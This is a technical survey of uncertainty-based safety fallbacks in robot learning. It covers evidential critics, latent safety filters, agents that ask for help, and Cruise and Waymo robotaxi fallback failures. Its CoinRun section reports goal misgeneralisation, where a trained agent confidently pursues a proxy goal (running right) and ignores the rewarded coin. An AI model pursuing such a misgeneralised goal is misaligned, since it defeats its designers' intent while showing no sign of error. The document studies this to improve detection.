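- The aleatoric variance, the expected value of v, is β/(α − 1).
- The epistemic variance, the variance of μ, is β/(ν(α − 1)).

Suppose α = 3 and β = 1 for three proposed actions. The last column uses the USB task's thresholds of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for epistemic variance.

| Action | m | ν | Risk | Epistemic variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
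| A | −1.1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | The arm carries it out |
| B | −1.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Recovery, because of uncertainty |
| C | 0.85 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | Recovery, because of risk |

Actions A and B have the same predicted risk. One standard deviation either side of m corresponds to a risk of 21% to 29% for A, but 14% to 40% for B.

Training minimises

−ln p(z) + λ|z − m|(2ν + α)

where p is the distribution of z after averaging over the unknown μ and v. It is a Student-t distribution with centre m, squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. The second term penalises the network for claiming strong evidence when its prediction is wrong.

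The conversion to z can make rare violations look less likely than they are. The critic limits y to between 0.01 and 0.99, so z lies between −4.6 and 4.6. If an action causes an immediate violation 10% of the time and is otherwise safe, the average z is about −3.7, which converts back to a risk of 2.5%. Thresholds chosen from real runs can partly compensate, but the output still isn't exactly the probability of a violation.

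### When the arm switches

The rule has two conditions, and either is enough:

recover if risk ≥ 0.65 or epistemic variance ≥ 0.45

The task policy keeps proposing actions during recovery and regains control once a proposal passes both tests. Shithil and Liu trained two critics and used the higher of the two risk estimates and the higher of the two uncertainty estimates, which makes the rule more cautious.

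They set the thresholds before online training, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs kept out of the training data. They tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the one that best separated safe from unsafe actions, excluding pairs that accepted or rejected nearly every action. Moving both thresholds by 20% changed the final success rate on the USB task by less than 5%. That is reassuring about task success, but they don't report how much the number of unsafe events changed.

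To train the recovery policy, human operators steered the arm from near-failure positions back to safer ones and recorded 200 of these movements. An offline algorithm, TD3+BC, then learned from the recordings. Learning by trial and error would have meant exploring close to failure. The reward for each step was −Q(s, a), so actions with a lower predicted risk received a higher reward, and an additional term kept the policy close to the operators' actions.

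Nothing checks the recovery action. When the critic is uncertain because the scene is unfamiliar, the arm switches to a recovery policy trained on 200 recordings near known kinds of failure. That policy may handle the scene no better than the task policy would.

### Nine hours of training per method

Shithil and Liu trained each method on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions and tested the final policy 50 times after each session. SERL is the training system that SEVI builds on, and SQRL is a critic that outputs only a risk estimate. SQRL and both versions of SEVI used the same recovery policy.

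| Method | Final success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety mechanism | 71% | 56 |
| SAC, no safety mechanism | 61% | 49 |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| SQRL, recovery based on risk | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, recovery based on risk only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, recovery based on risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

Unsafe events occurred about once every 12 minutes with the full method, compared with once every 5 minutes with SQRL. There were only three sessions, but this difference is much larger than the variation between them (standard deviations of 3 to 4 events).

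Almost all of the improvement came from the uncertainty condition, since the risk-only version did about as well as SQRL. Shithil and Liu also tested the condition with two kinds of recovery movement, keeping the critic and thresholds fixed. Turning the condition on again halved unsafe events, from 32 or 33 to 15 or 16.

This doesn't prove that uncertainty was the right thing to measure, because adding a second condition makes the arm switch to recovery more readily, and lowering the risk threshold would do the same. Testing a risk-only version with a lower threshold would show how much of the benefit came from extra caution. In simulation, the gains over SQRL were smaller. SEVI had 154 unsafe events to SQRL's 220 when removing a block from a stack, and 310 to SQRL's 358 when placing a nut on a peg.

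### New objects and cables

Shithil and Liu also tested the critics purely as detectors of unsafe runs. For the changed conditions, they added unfamiliar objects around the USB port and rearranged the cables. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates in the table, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.5.

| Detector | Unsafe runs caught (familiar / changed) | Safe runs without an alarm (familiar / changed) | Balanced accuracy (familiar / changed) |
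|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | 58% / 51% | 81% / 65% | 0.70 / 0.58 |
| Ensemble of five critics | 82% / 43% | 75% / 85% | 0.79 / 0.64 |
| SEVI, risk only | 52% / 54% | 80% / 64% | 0.66 / 0.59 |
| SEVI | 82% / 57% | 86% / 91% | 0.84 / 0.74 |

SEVI was the best detector in both conditions, but it missed 43% of unsafe runs in the changed one. The fall in balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.74 understates the problem, because SEVI also raised fewer false alarms, which partly offset the additional missed failures. A detector that responded to unfamiliarity should have become more likely to raise an alarm. The change was easy to measure, since the critic's internal features were more than 8.5 units from their usual average, compared with about 1.2 in normal runs.

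The table's comparison of SEVI with a version that ignores uncertainty doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the two must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their thresholds. If SEVI raises an alarm for high risk or high uncertainty, it should raise at least as many alarms as the other version would with the same critic and risk threshold. But in the changed condition, 91% of safe runs had no alarm with SEVI, compared with 64% for the other version.

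The hardware training sessions all used the same task set-up, so they don't show how many unsafe events would happen with new objects and cables, where the detector is much weaker.

SEVI's critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the USB task, compared with 8.2 for the ensemble. Shithil and Liu present this speed as an advantage, but the arm has 100 milliseconds for each decision, so the ensemble would also have been fast enough. They didn't use an ensemble to trigger recovery, so it is unclear whether evidential regression would prevent more accidents than an ensemble would.

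### The same fit with different uncertainties

Theorists have a more basic objection, that the training data don't determine the epistemic variance. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out that the first term of the loss depends on ν and β only through the scale of the Student-t distribution, and many pairs of ν and β give the same scale. In the following example, α is 3 and the squared scale is always 2/3.

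| ν | β | Fit to the data | Epistemic variance | Result at a threshold of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | Same | 0.09 | The arm continues |
| 1 | 1.00 | Same | 0.50 | Recovery |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | Same | 0.91 | Recovery |

We cannot tell from any amount of data which row is right, because all three give the same predictions. The penalty term is lowest for the smallest ν whatever the data, so ν would drift towards zero if training continued for long enough.

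In practice, training stops before that happens. Meinert and colleagues found that large errors early in training push ν down fastest, so it ends up lowest where the network was slow to fit the data. The "epistemic" variance therefore mainly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. Learning speed often correlates with how much data the region had, which explains why the method tends to work, but it also correlates with noise. When Meinert and colleagues made one half of a dataset ten times noisier than the other, some of the noise appeared in the epistemic estimate.

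*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of methods: their loss functions do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The likely reason, according to *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), is that each training example supplies only an outcome. A loss can compare a predicted probability with many outcomes, but the data contain nothing to compare with an estimate of that probability's reliability. The paper concludes that any such estimate needs a prior assumption, which influences how much uncertainty the network expresses.

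*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for judging the uncertainty that evidential networks report. Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 datasets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each and used the variation between their predictions as the standard. The uncertainty that evidential networks reported was quite different from this variation, especially where there were no data. The strength of the penalty, λ in SEVI's loss, sets what they call an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole. Changing λ therefore changes the reported uncertainty without adding any information about the world.

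During training, the network can also fail to learn from examples where its estimated uncertainty is very high. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the training signal can shrink to zero on these examples. An additional loss term fixes this.

The method can still be useful for SEVI. Meinert and colleagues note that if high uncertainty only triggers a fallback, its exact value matters less, and a rough indicator that needs no examples of unfamiliar data is valuable. SEVI needs a roughly correct ranking of actions and a threshold that fits the critic's uncertainty scale. Choosing the threshold from real runs fits it to one trained critic. A newly trained critic could have a different scale and so would need new thresholds, and the scale may also change when the scene does.

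### What the data-coverage test can answer

Shithil and Liu tested whether their uncertainty estimate reflects a lack of data. They recorded 200 failures in which the arm got stuck in a narrow space between two video ports. They trained three critics on 20 of these failures, three on 100 and three on all 200, and measured the uncertainty on 50 further failures from the same place. It was highest for the critics trained on 20 failures and lowest for those trained on 200.

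The uncertainty estimate therefore does respond to the amount of data, as SEVI needs it to. This is worth checking because Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that many evidential methods train the network towards a target that doesn't depend on the number of examples. Their analysis mainly covers classification and describes ideal training with unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the result.

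But Meinert and colleagues' explanation predicts the same decline, because a network fits a region faster when it has more examples from it. To tell the two explanations apart, Shithil and Liu would need a region with plenty of data and very random outcomes, such as a connector that jams by chance half the time. A true epistemic estimate would be low there, while an estimate that tracks learning speed might be high.

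All the test failures also came from the same place as the training data, so the experiment measures the part of epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can remove. It doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate is high in places the arm has never been, and the missed failures among new objects and cables suggest that the estimate is often too low.

### Looking for danger in imagined futures

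SEVI's critic learns about risk from recorded steps. A robot can instead learn a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action, and check those predictions for danger. Shithil and Liu argue that such models can be too optimistic where data are scarce, though they didn't test one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a method designed to correct this weakness.

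Their world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts the next latent state. A safety margin ℓ(z) is negative if the state is a failure. The safety value is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

apart from a discount factor used in training. V is the worst margin the robot will meet if it does its best to stay safe from now on. For example, suppose the current margin is 0.8, and the best that can follow is 0.3 if the robot moves left and −0.2 if it moves right. V is then 0.3, and the robot can still escape by moving left. If moving right were the only option, V would be −0.2, so failure would already be unavoidable even though nothing had gone wrong yet. SEVI's risk value is different, because it predicts what will happen if the robot keeps following its policy.

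At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is too low, a fallback policy instead chooses the action with the highest V.

The filter depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a region that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that a car entering the region would jump to a safe place, so the filter detected no danger.

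Seo and colleagues' remedy is to count high uncertainty as a kind of failure. They changed the margin to

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where u is the uncertainty of the last predicted step, ε is a threshold and κ sets the scale. The margin is now negative whenever u exceeds ε. Because V looks ahead, the robot also avoids states from which it couldn't help reaching an uncertain one.

To calculate u, they trained an ensemble to predict the next latent state. They took the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction, a measure of its spread, and subtracted the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero, so noise alone doesn't raise u. They set ε with a version of conformal prediction that treats each whole trajectory as one example. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but doesn't guarantee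 that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

They also added a check that SEVI lacks, which stops the robot if u is above the threshold even for the fallback action. In a test on a tower of wooden Jenga blocks, the robot carried on when the target block had a new colour, but stopped when the whole scene looked very different.

### How well the filter worked

In simulation, a robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results of 1,000 trials for each filter.

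| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| With both kinds of uncertainty mixed | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped the robot complete its task more than it helped safety. The version that combined them had slightly fewer failures, but it switched to the recovery policy so often that more than a quarter of trials ran out of time.

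Seo and colleagues also tried subtracting uncertainty from the reward during training, as MOPO does. The resulting policy failed in 63% of trials. Adding the filter to that policy reduced failures to 26%, although a third of trials then ran out of time.

Including uncertainty helped the filter when the training data had gaps. In the driving task, the filter was trained on 1,000 careful drives and a varying number of random ones. With 50 random drives, including uncertainty raised its balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.93. With 500, it scored 0.97 with or without uncertainty.

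On a real arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each knocked over the Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and 8% with the uncertainty-aware one. The test probably overstates how well both filters work, because the recorded actions don't change after an intervention. Once a filter has moved the arm off course, the remaining actions may miss the tower altogether. The replays also included no successful sequences, so they don't show how often a filter would interrupt actions that would have succeeded.

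### "Biased Dreams"

Seo and colleagues' method relies on the ensemble disagreeing when the imagined future is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the same type of world model in four simulated tasks, including running and balancing a pole. They trained five models per task, each with an ensemble of five networks to measure uncertainty.

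For each trained model, the researchers picked the ten starting states with the least disagreement as familiar and the ten with the most disagreement as unfamiliar. From each of these states, they used the model to predict ten sequences of 50 steps. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the simulated body positions with the predicted ones.

| Starting state | Ensemble disagreement | Real prediction error |
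|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stayed low | Grew |
| Unfamiliar | Started high, then quickly fell to the familiar level | Grew |

Disagreement between the networks was a good sign of an unfamiliar start but a poor guide to how wrong the imagined sequence had become. Berger and colleagues suggest that the model pulls imagined sequences back towards situations that were common in training, where the networks agree even though the real robot would be somewhere else. The jumping car in Seo and colleagues' example may be an extreme case of this. Another model predicted joint positions and speeds directly, without compressing images. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became wildly unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

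The rewards in the imagined sequences were also too high, probably because well-practised situations tend to be successful ones. A policy trained on these sequences could overestimate how well it will do in the real environment.

Berger and colleagues used disagreement between the networks to decide which starting states were unfamiliar, so their unfamiliar group leaves out any state in which the networks agreed but were wrong from the first step. Their evidence for the pull towards common situations comes mainly from two-dimensional plots, which they describe as observations, not definitive findings. They also didn't test a safety filter.

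Seo and colleagues' filter should be little affected when uncertainty fades after an unfamiliar start. V is the worst margin along the whole sequence, so one moment of high uncertainty makes it negative, even if the networks agree again later. The robot also receives new camera images at every step, and Berger and colleagues found that predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate when the model could correct itself in this way.

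Familiar starts are the greater concern, because disagreement never rises and V has no rise to record. The filter learns its values from imagined sequences of up to 30 steps, and some of these could drift towards success where the real robot would have an accident, without disagreement crossing the threshold. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the filter classes it as familiar. Engineers could look for such cases by replaying imagined sequences that the filter rates as safe, first in a simulator and then at low speed on the robot.

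## CoinRun: when an agent should ask for help

The robot arm and the latent safety filter both intervene when a network's uncertainty is high, so neither helps when the network is wrong but its uncertainty is low. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game that shows how this can happen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the game, and the coin is the only source of reward.

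In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the end wall. When they then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

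### What the agent had learned

Counting coins understates the failure. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. But an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it, and the paper's baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Two further tests examined which goal the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues showed its critic 950 images from different stages of a level. The critic's value estimates were much higher near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the policy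 had learned to move right.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But designers have to suspect the coin's position before they can make either change, and the 100,000 levels already varied in almost every other way.

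Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation formally, using two probabilities for a recorded path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's average probability under policies that pursue some goal. The second, p_dev(τ), is its average probability under simple reaction rules with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that wandered at random and 0.9999 for one that always found the real goal, so this probability alone can't distinguish the right goal from the wrong one.

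### Confident about the wrong goal

An uncertainty estimate has little to detect here, because the coin covers only a few pixels and the rest of the screen looks as it did in training. The agent's action probabilities describe how sure it is about the next move to the right, not whether it should be going right. The members of an ensemble would probably all make the same mistake, because agents trained from different random seeds behaved consistently. In Young's terms, only data from elsewhere can remove this uncertainty. Another million levels with the coin at the end wouldn't remove it, because they would fit "reach the coin" and "run right" equally well.

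*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent could ask for help in time. Whenever the agent asked, an expert chose the agent's next action. The expert was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The researchers tried five triggers for asking, all based on the first agent's action probabilities, such as a low probability for its preferred action. They set the thresholds using confidence levels recorded during training.

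When the threshold was set so that 20% of training steps fell below it, the agent asked for help in very nearly 20% of test steps, and the same held at other percentages. Moving the coin therefore barely changed the agent's overall confidence. All five triggers still improved on never asking, but the agent mostly asked at the end wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

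Asking at random worked significantly better than any of the five and about as well as Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns a tight sphere around the training data and scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. The likely reason is timing. If help could steer the agent to the coin during eight steps, asking at random 20% of the time produces at least one request during those steps in 83% of levels, while a confidence trigger can use up the same number of requests at the wall.

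To see how much better a rule for requesting help could perform, Trinh and colleagues trained two request policies directly on the test levels, with the expert available. Both far outperformed every other method. The policy that received the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features and asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

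Trinh and colleagues suggest that the first agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. That would explain why triggers based on them fail, but the evidence is indirect. Training a small network to read the coin's position from those features would test this more directly.

### The price of a request

An agent that asked at every step would never need to judge its own competence, but the expert would be doing all the work. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark called YRC-Bench around this trade-off. At each step, a rule gives control either to the trained agent, called the novice, or to an expert. Each step under the expert's control has a price:

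price = α × (expert's average return / expert's average episode length)

At α = 0 help is free. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task earns about zero.

Suppose the moved coin is worth 10 points and the expert always collects it in 50 steps. At α = 0.5, each step of help then subtracts 0.1 points. Suppose also that eight steps of help near the coin are enough to collect it.

| Rule | Chance of getting the coin | Cost of help | Expected score |
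|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 59% | 0 | 5.9 |
| Always ask | 100% | 5 | 5.0 |
| Ask for the eight steps near the coin | 100% | 0.8 | 9.2 |

Let p be the probability that the agent will miss the coin without help, and e the probability that it will miss the coin even with help. Asking for k steps at price c pays if the expected gain is greater than the cost:

(p − e) × 10 > k × c, or p > e + kc/10

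With a perfect expert, asking for eight steps of help is worthwhile when p is above 8%. If help fails 5% of the time, that threshold rises to 13%. Handing over the whole level is worthwhile only when p is above 50%, so with this penalty for help, never asking is better than always asking.

How well the formula works depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. If the agent missed the coin in 3% of training levels and still uses that figure after the coin is moved, it won't ask for help, even though its real chance of missing the coin is now 41%. Lowering the penalty for asking enough to change this would also make the agent ask in thousands of ordinary levels.

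### How the rules compare

In YRC-Bench, designers choosing a rule can use the novice and its training tasks, but not the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test on the training tasks. The novice stands in for the expert, a deliberately under-trained copy stands in for the novice, and designers keep the threshold that works best. They still need the novice's average score on the test tasks to decide how weak the copy should be.

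They compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. Each method's score combined its results over six values of α. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a frequency chosen in rehearsal, again did surprisingly well. Triggers based on action confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

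The comparison with Deep SVDD may be unfair to novelty detection. The researchers used its default settings. Their appendix also describes handing over control when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would mean asking for help in the most familiar situations. This may only be an error in the description, but if the code does the same, the result is weak evidence against novelty detection.

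Danesh and colleagues also trained rules for requesting help by trial and error, but these serve only as an upper benchmark because their training had access to the expert and the test tasks. The learned rules did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 of the 19 environments. On the robot-arm tasks, even the weakest learned rule scored 14% to 40% higher than the best ordinary one. Simple triggers came close to the learned rules in three environments, including one with a strip of lava as the hazard.

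Better thresholds would not close most of the gap. Choosing thresholds using the real test conditions barely changed scores in most environments, though CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. The larger limitation is that a cut-off on a single number can't represent a rule such as "ask when the coin is not where it usually is". Learned rules also did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observation, which fits what Trinh and colleagues found about the novice's internal features.

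The benchmark's CoinRun test trains the novice on easy levels and tests it on hard ones, where it is more likely to struggle visibly, but doesn't move the coin. The experts are also programs, and the penalty for asking them for help is fixed, whereas real helpers make mistakes and become scarce when many machines ask at once.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

A robot can also ask because the instruction is unclear. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot may need to ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each of the five a probability. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. UNIQ used the same method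 to scale its critics' disagreement.

For each of 400 example tasks with known correct answers, the program records an error equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option. It calculates q̂ from these errors in the usual way. In a new task, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose.

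Suppose q̂ is 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the cut-off and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is, and the robot picks it up. A poor model leads to a lower cut-off, so the robot asks more often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action in the sequence.

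Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The target was 75% success. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold so that Simple Set had the same planning success as KnowNo. They ran both methods 50 times.

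| Method | Task success | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |

KnowNo succeeded about as often with fewer questions, though the robot still asked in nearly every trial. On a mobile robot in an office kitchen, it asked for help in 67% of tasks, compared with 81% for Simple Set. With a weaker language model, planning success stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help more often, in 86% of tasks.

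The guarantee makes the usual assumption that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks. It also assumes that people answer correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene fully, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. If 20% of new tasks were of a kind that calibration never covered, and the correct option was always filtered out in those tasks, a guaranteed 85% would fall to 0.8 × 85% = 68%.

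CoinRun is the extreme case. Suppose engineers calibrated the same method on levels with the coin at the end, where the agent nearly always gave the correct action a probability above 0.9. The cut-off would then be about 0.9. If the agent reached a moved coin and gave "run right" a probability of 0.97, no other action would pass the cut-off, and the agent would run past the coin without asking for help. Recalibrating on levels with moved coins would help, but someone would have to know that conditions had changed and label new examples. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step tasks.

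### Can asking prevent catastrophe?

Learning from mistakes doesn't help an agent whose first mistake is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that never observes a reward and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

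The first theorem shows that, in general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero as T grows, there are environments in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and gives each its own correct action, so the agent can't learn the correct action in one section from an answer in another.

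For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely sections, and the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections then remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. In the proof's construction, a wrong action adds an average risk of at most 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 of them leave a chance of about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, of avoiding catastrophe.

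The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Under that condition, an algorithm exists whose regret and rate of questions both approach zero as T grows. The agent maintains a learned guess at the mentor's policy. Before acting on it, the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks for help if even that one is too different from the current situation. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its guess. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each.

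Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved in a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, that such an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, without resets and even if it never meets the same state twice.

The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks for help, and must answer before the agent acts. The mentor needn't be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is useless if the mentor is reckless.

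The assumption about similar states is more demanding. It requires that if the mentor recommended an action in state s′, using that action in state s changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L. Two CoinRun states that differ only in whether there is a coin on a ledge are almost identical in pixels, yet the right action differs. They may be even closer in the trained agent's internal features. The theory needs a measure of distance in which the coin matters, and the CoinRun agents seem to have lacked one. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm in effect requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist.

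The number of questions is also a practical obstacle. In the 2025 version, it grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With ten dimensions and constants ignored, the agent would still ask for help on about half of its steps after a million steps. The rate would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

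### When the helper is out of its depth

A helper can also face conditions it never trained for. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) tests a system that hands control to specialist networks instead of people. The specialists had trained on a simulated robot whose torso was set to three and five times its normal mass. The researchers then introduced four other changes and let the system keep its ordinary policy if conditions looked close enough to normal.

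| Change | Score, ordinary policy | Score with specialists available | How often a specialist took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass doubled | 40.1 | 35.9 | 70.2% |
| Gear setting of 0.3 | 62.5 | 62.2 | 54.3% |
| Friction setting of 0.2 | 934.9 | 926.9 | 1.1% |
| Damping doubled | 975.5 | 972.8 | 0.4% |

The specialists didn't raise the average score in any of the four conditions, although every difference was small compared with the variation between results. With the changed friction and damping, the system almost always kept the ordinary policy, which was still working well. With the doubled torso mass, the ordinary policy was failing, so requesting help was the right choice, but the specialists did no better. In the cost formula, e was about as high as p, so a request wasn't worth any cost.

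## Robotaxis: when stopping or asking is the wrong response

Robotaxis use the same kinds of fallback as the robots in earlier cases. After a collision, or in a scene it can't interpret, a driverless car can stop where it is, pull over or ask a remote worker what to do. Two incidents in San Francisco show how these responses can fail. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over. In December 2025, cars operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked junctions during a power cut while they waited for remote staff to answer.

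Both companies have published only part of how their cars make decisions. The engineering report on the Cruise crash mentions a deep network that predicted how other road users would move, but Cruise removed most of the description of the planner. The published accounts don't show whether reinforcement learning chose any of the actions described here, so the incidents are evidence about the design of fallbacks but don't test a particular learning algorithm.

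### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

Engineers call the aim of such a fallback a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the industry standard requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian then began to cross ahead of them against the signal. The table draws on Koopman's timeline and on an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

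| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −4.7 | The pedestrian stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends its first braking command | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian | 18.6 |
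| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a second stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Before the impact, the car's software had checked whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would enter its path, but not whether they would hit each other. Exponent concludes that the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting them. But it also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The Nissan hit the pedestrian two seconds before that point, so Exponent's figures support Koopman's view that the car had time to stop.

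After the impact, the software had to estimate what the car had hit and where. It treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so losing track of the pedestrian made no difference to this step. Its mistake about the location did matter. It concluded that the impact was from the side because the pedestrian was so close to the car that the laser scanners could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane.

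The car would have made an emergency stop if it had detected a frontal impact. Instead, it misjudged the collision as a side impact, for which the rule was to stop in the outermost lane. It started moving again to do this a twentieth of a second after it had halted. It was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite misjudging the impact.

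Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. The dragging ended when a different fallback stopped the car. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so the wheels turned by different amounts, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Without this stop, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software still hadn't recognised the person under the car, but this fallback used the wheel sensors, which the earlier mistake about the pedestrian's position had not affected.

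### How the fallback inherits the error

A simple model shows why a usually reliable estimate can be too weak a basis for moving. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car. Staying put costs 1, for the blocked lane and the risk of another crash. Pulling over costs nothing if nobody is there and D if somebody is. Pulling over is then better only if

p × D < 1, or p < 1/D

With D = 1,000, the car should move only if p is below 0.1%. Suppose the software reports a side impact, and 98% of such reports are right, but a person is trapped in the other 2%. Then p is 2%, and the expected loss is 20 for pulling over and 1 for staying put. A rule that considers only the most likely impact location effectively sets p to zero, and the published account suggests that Cruise's rule worked this way.

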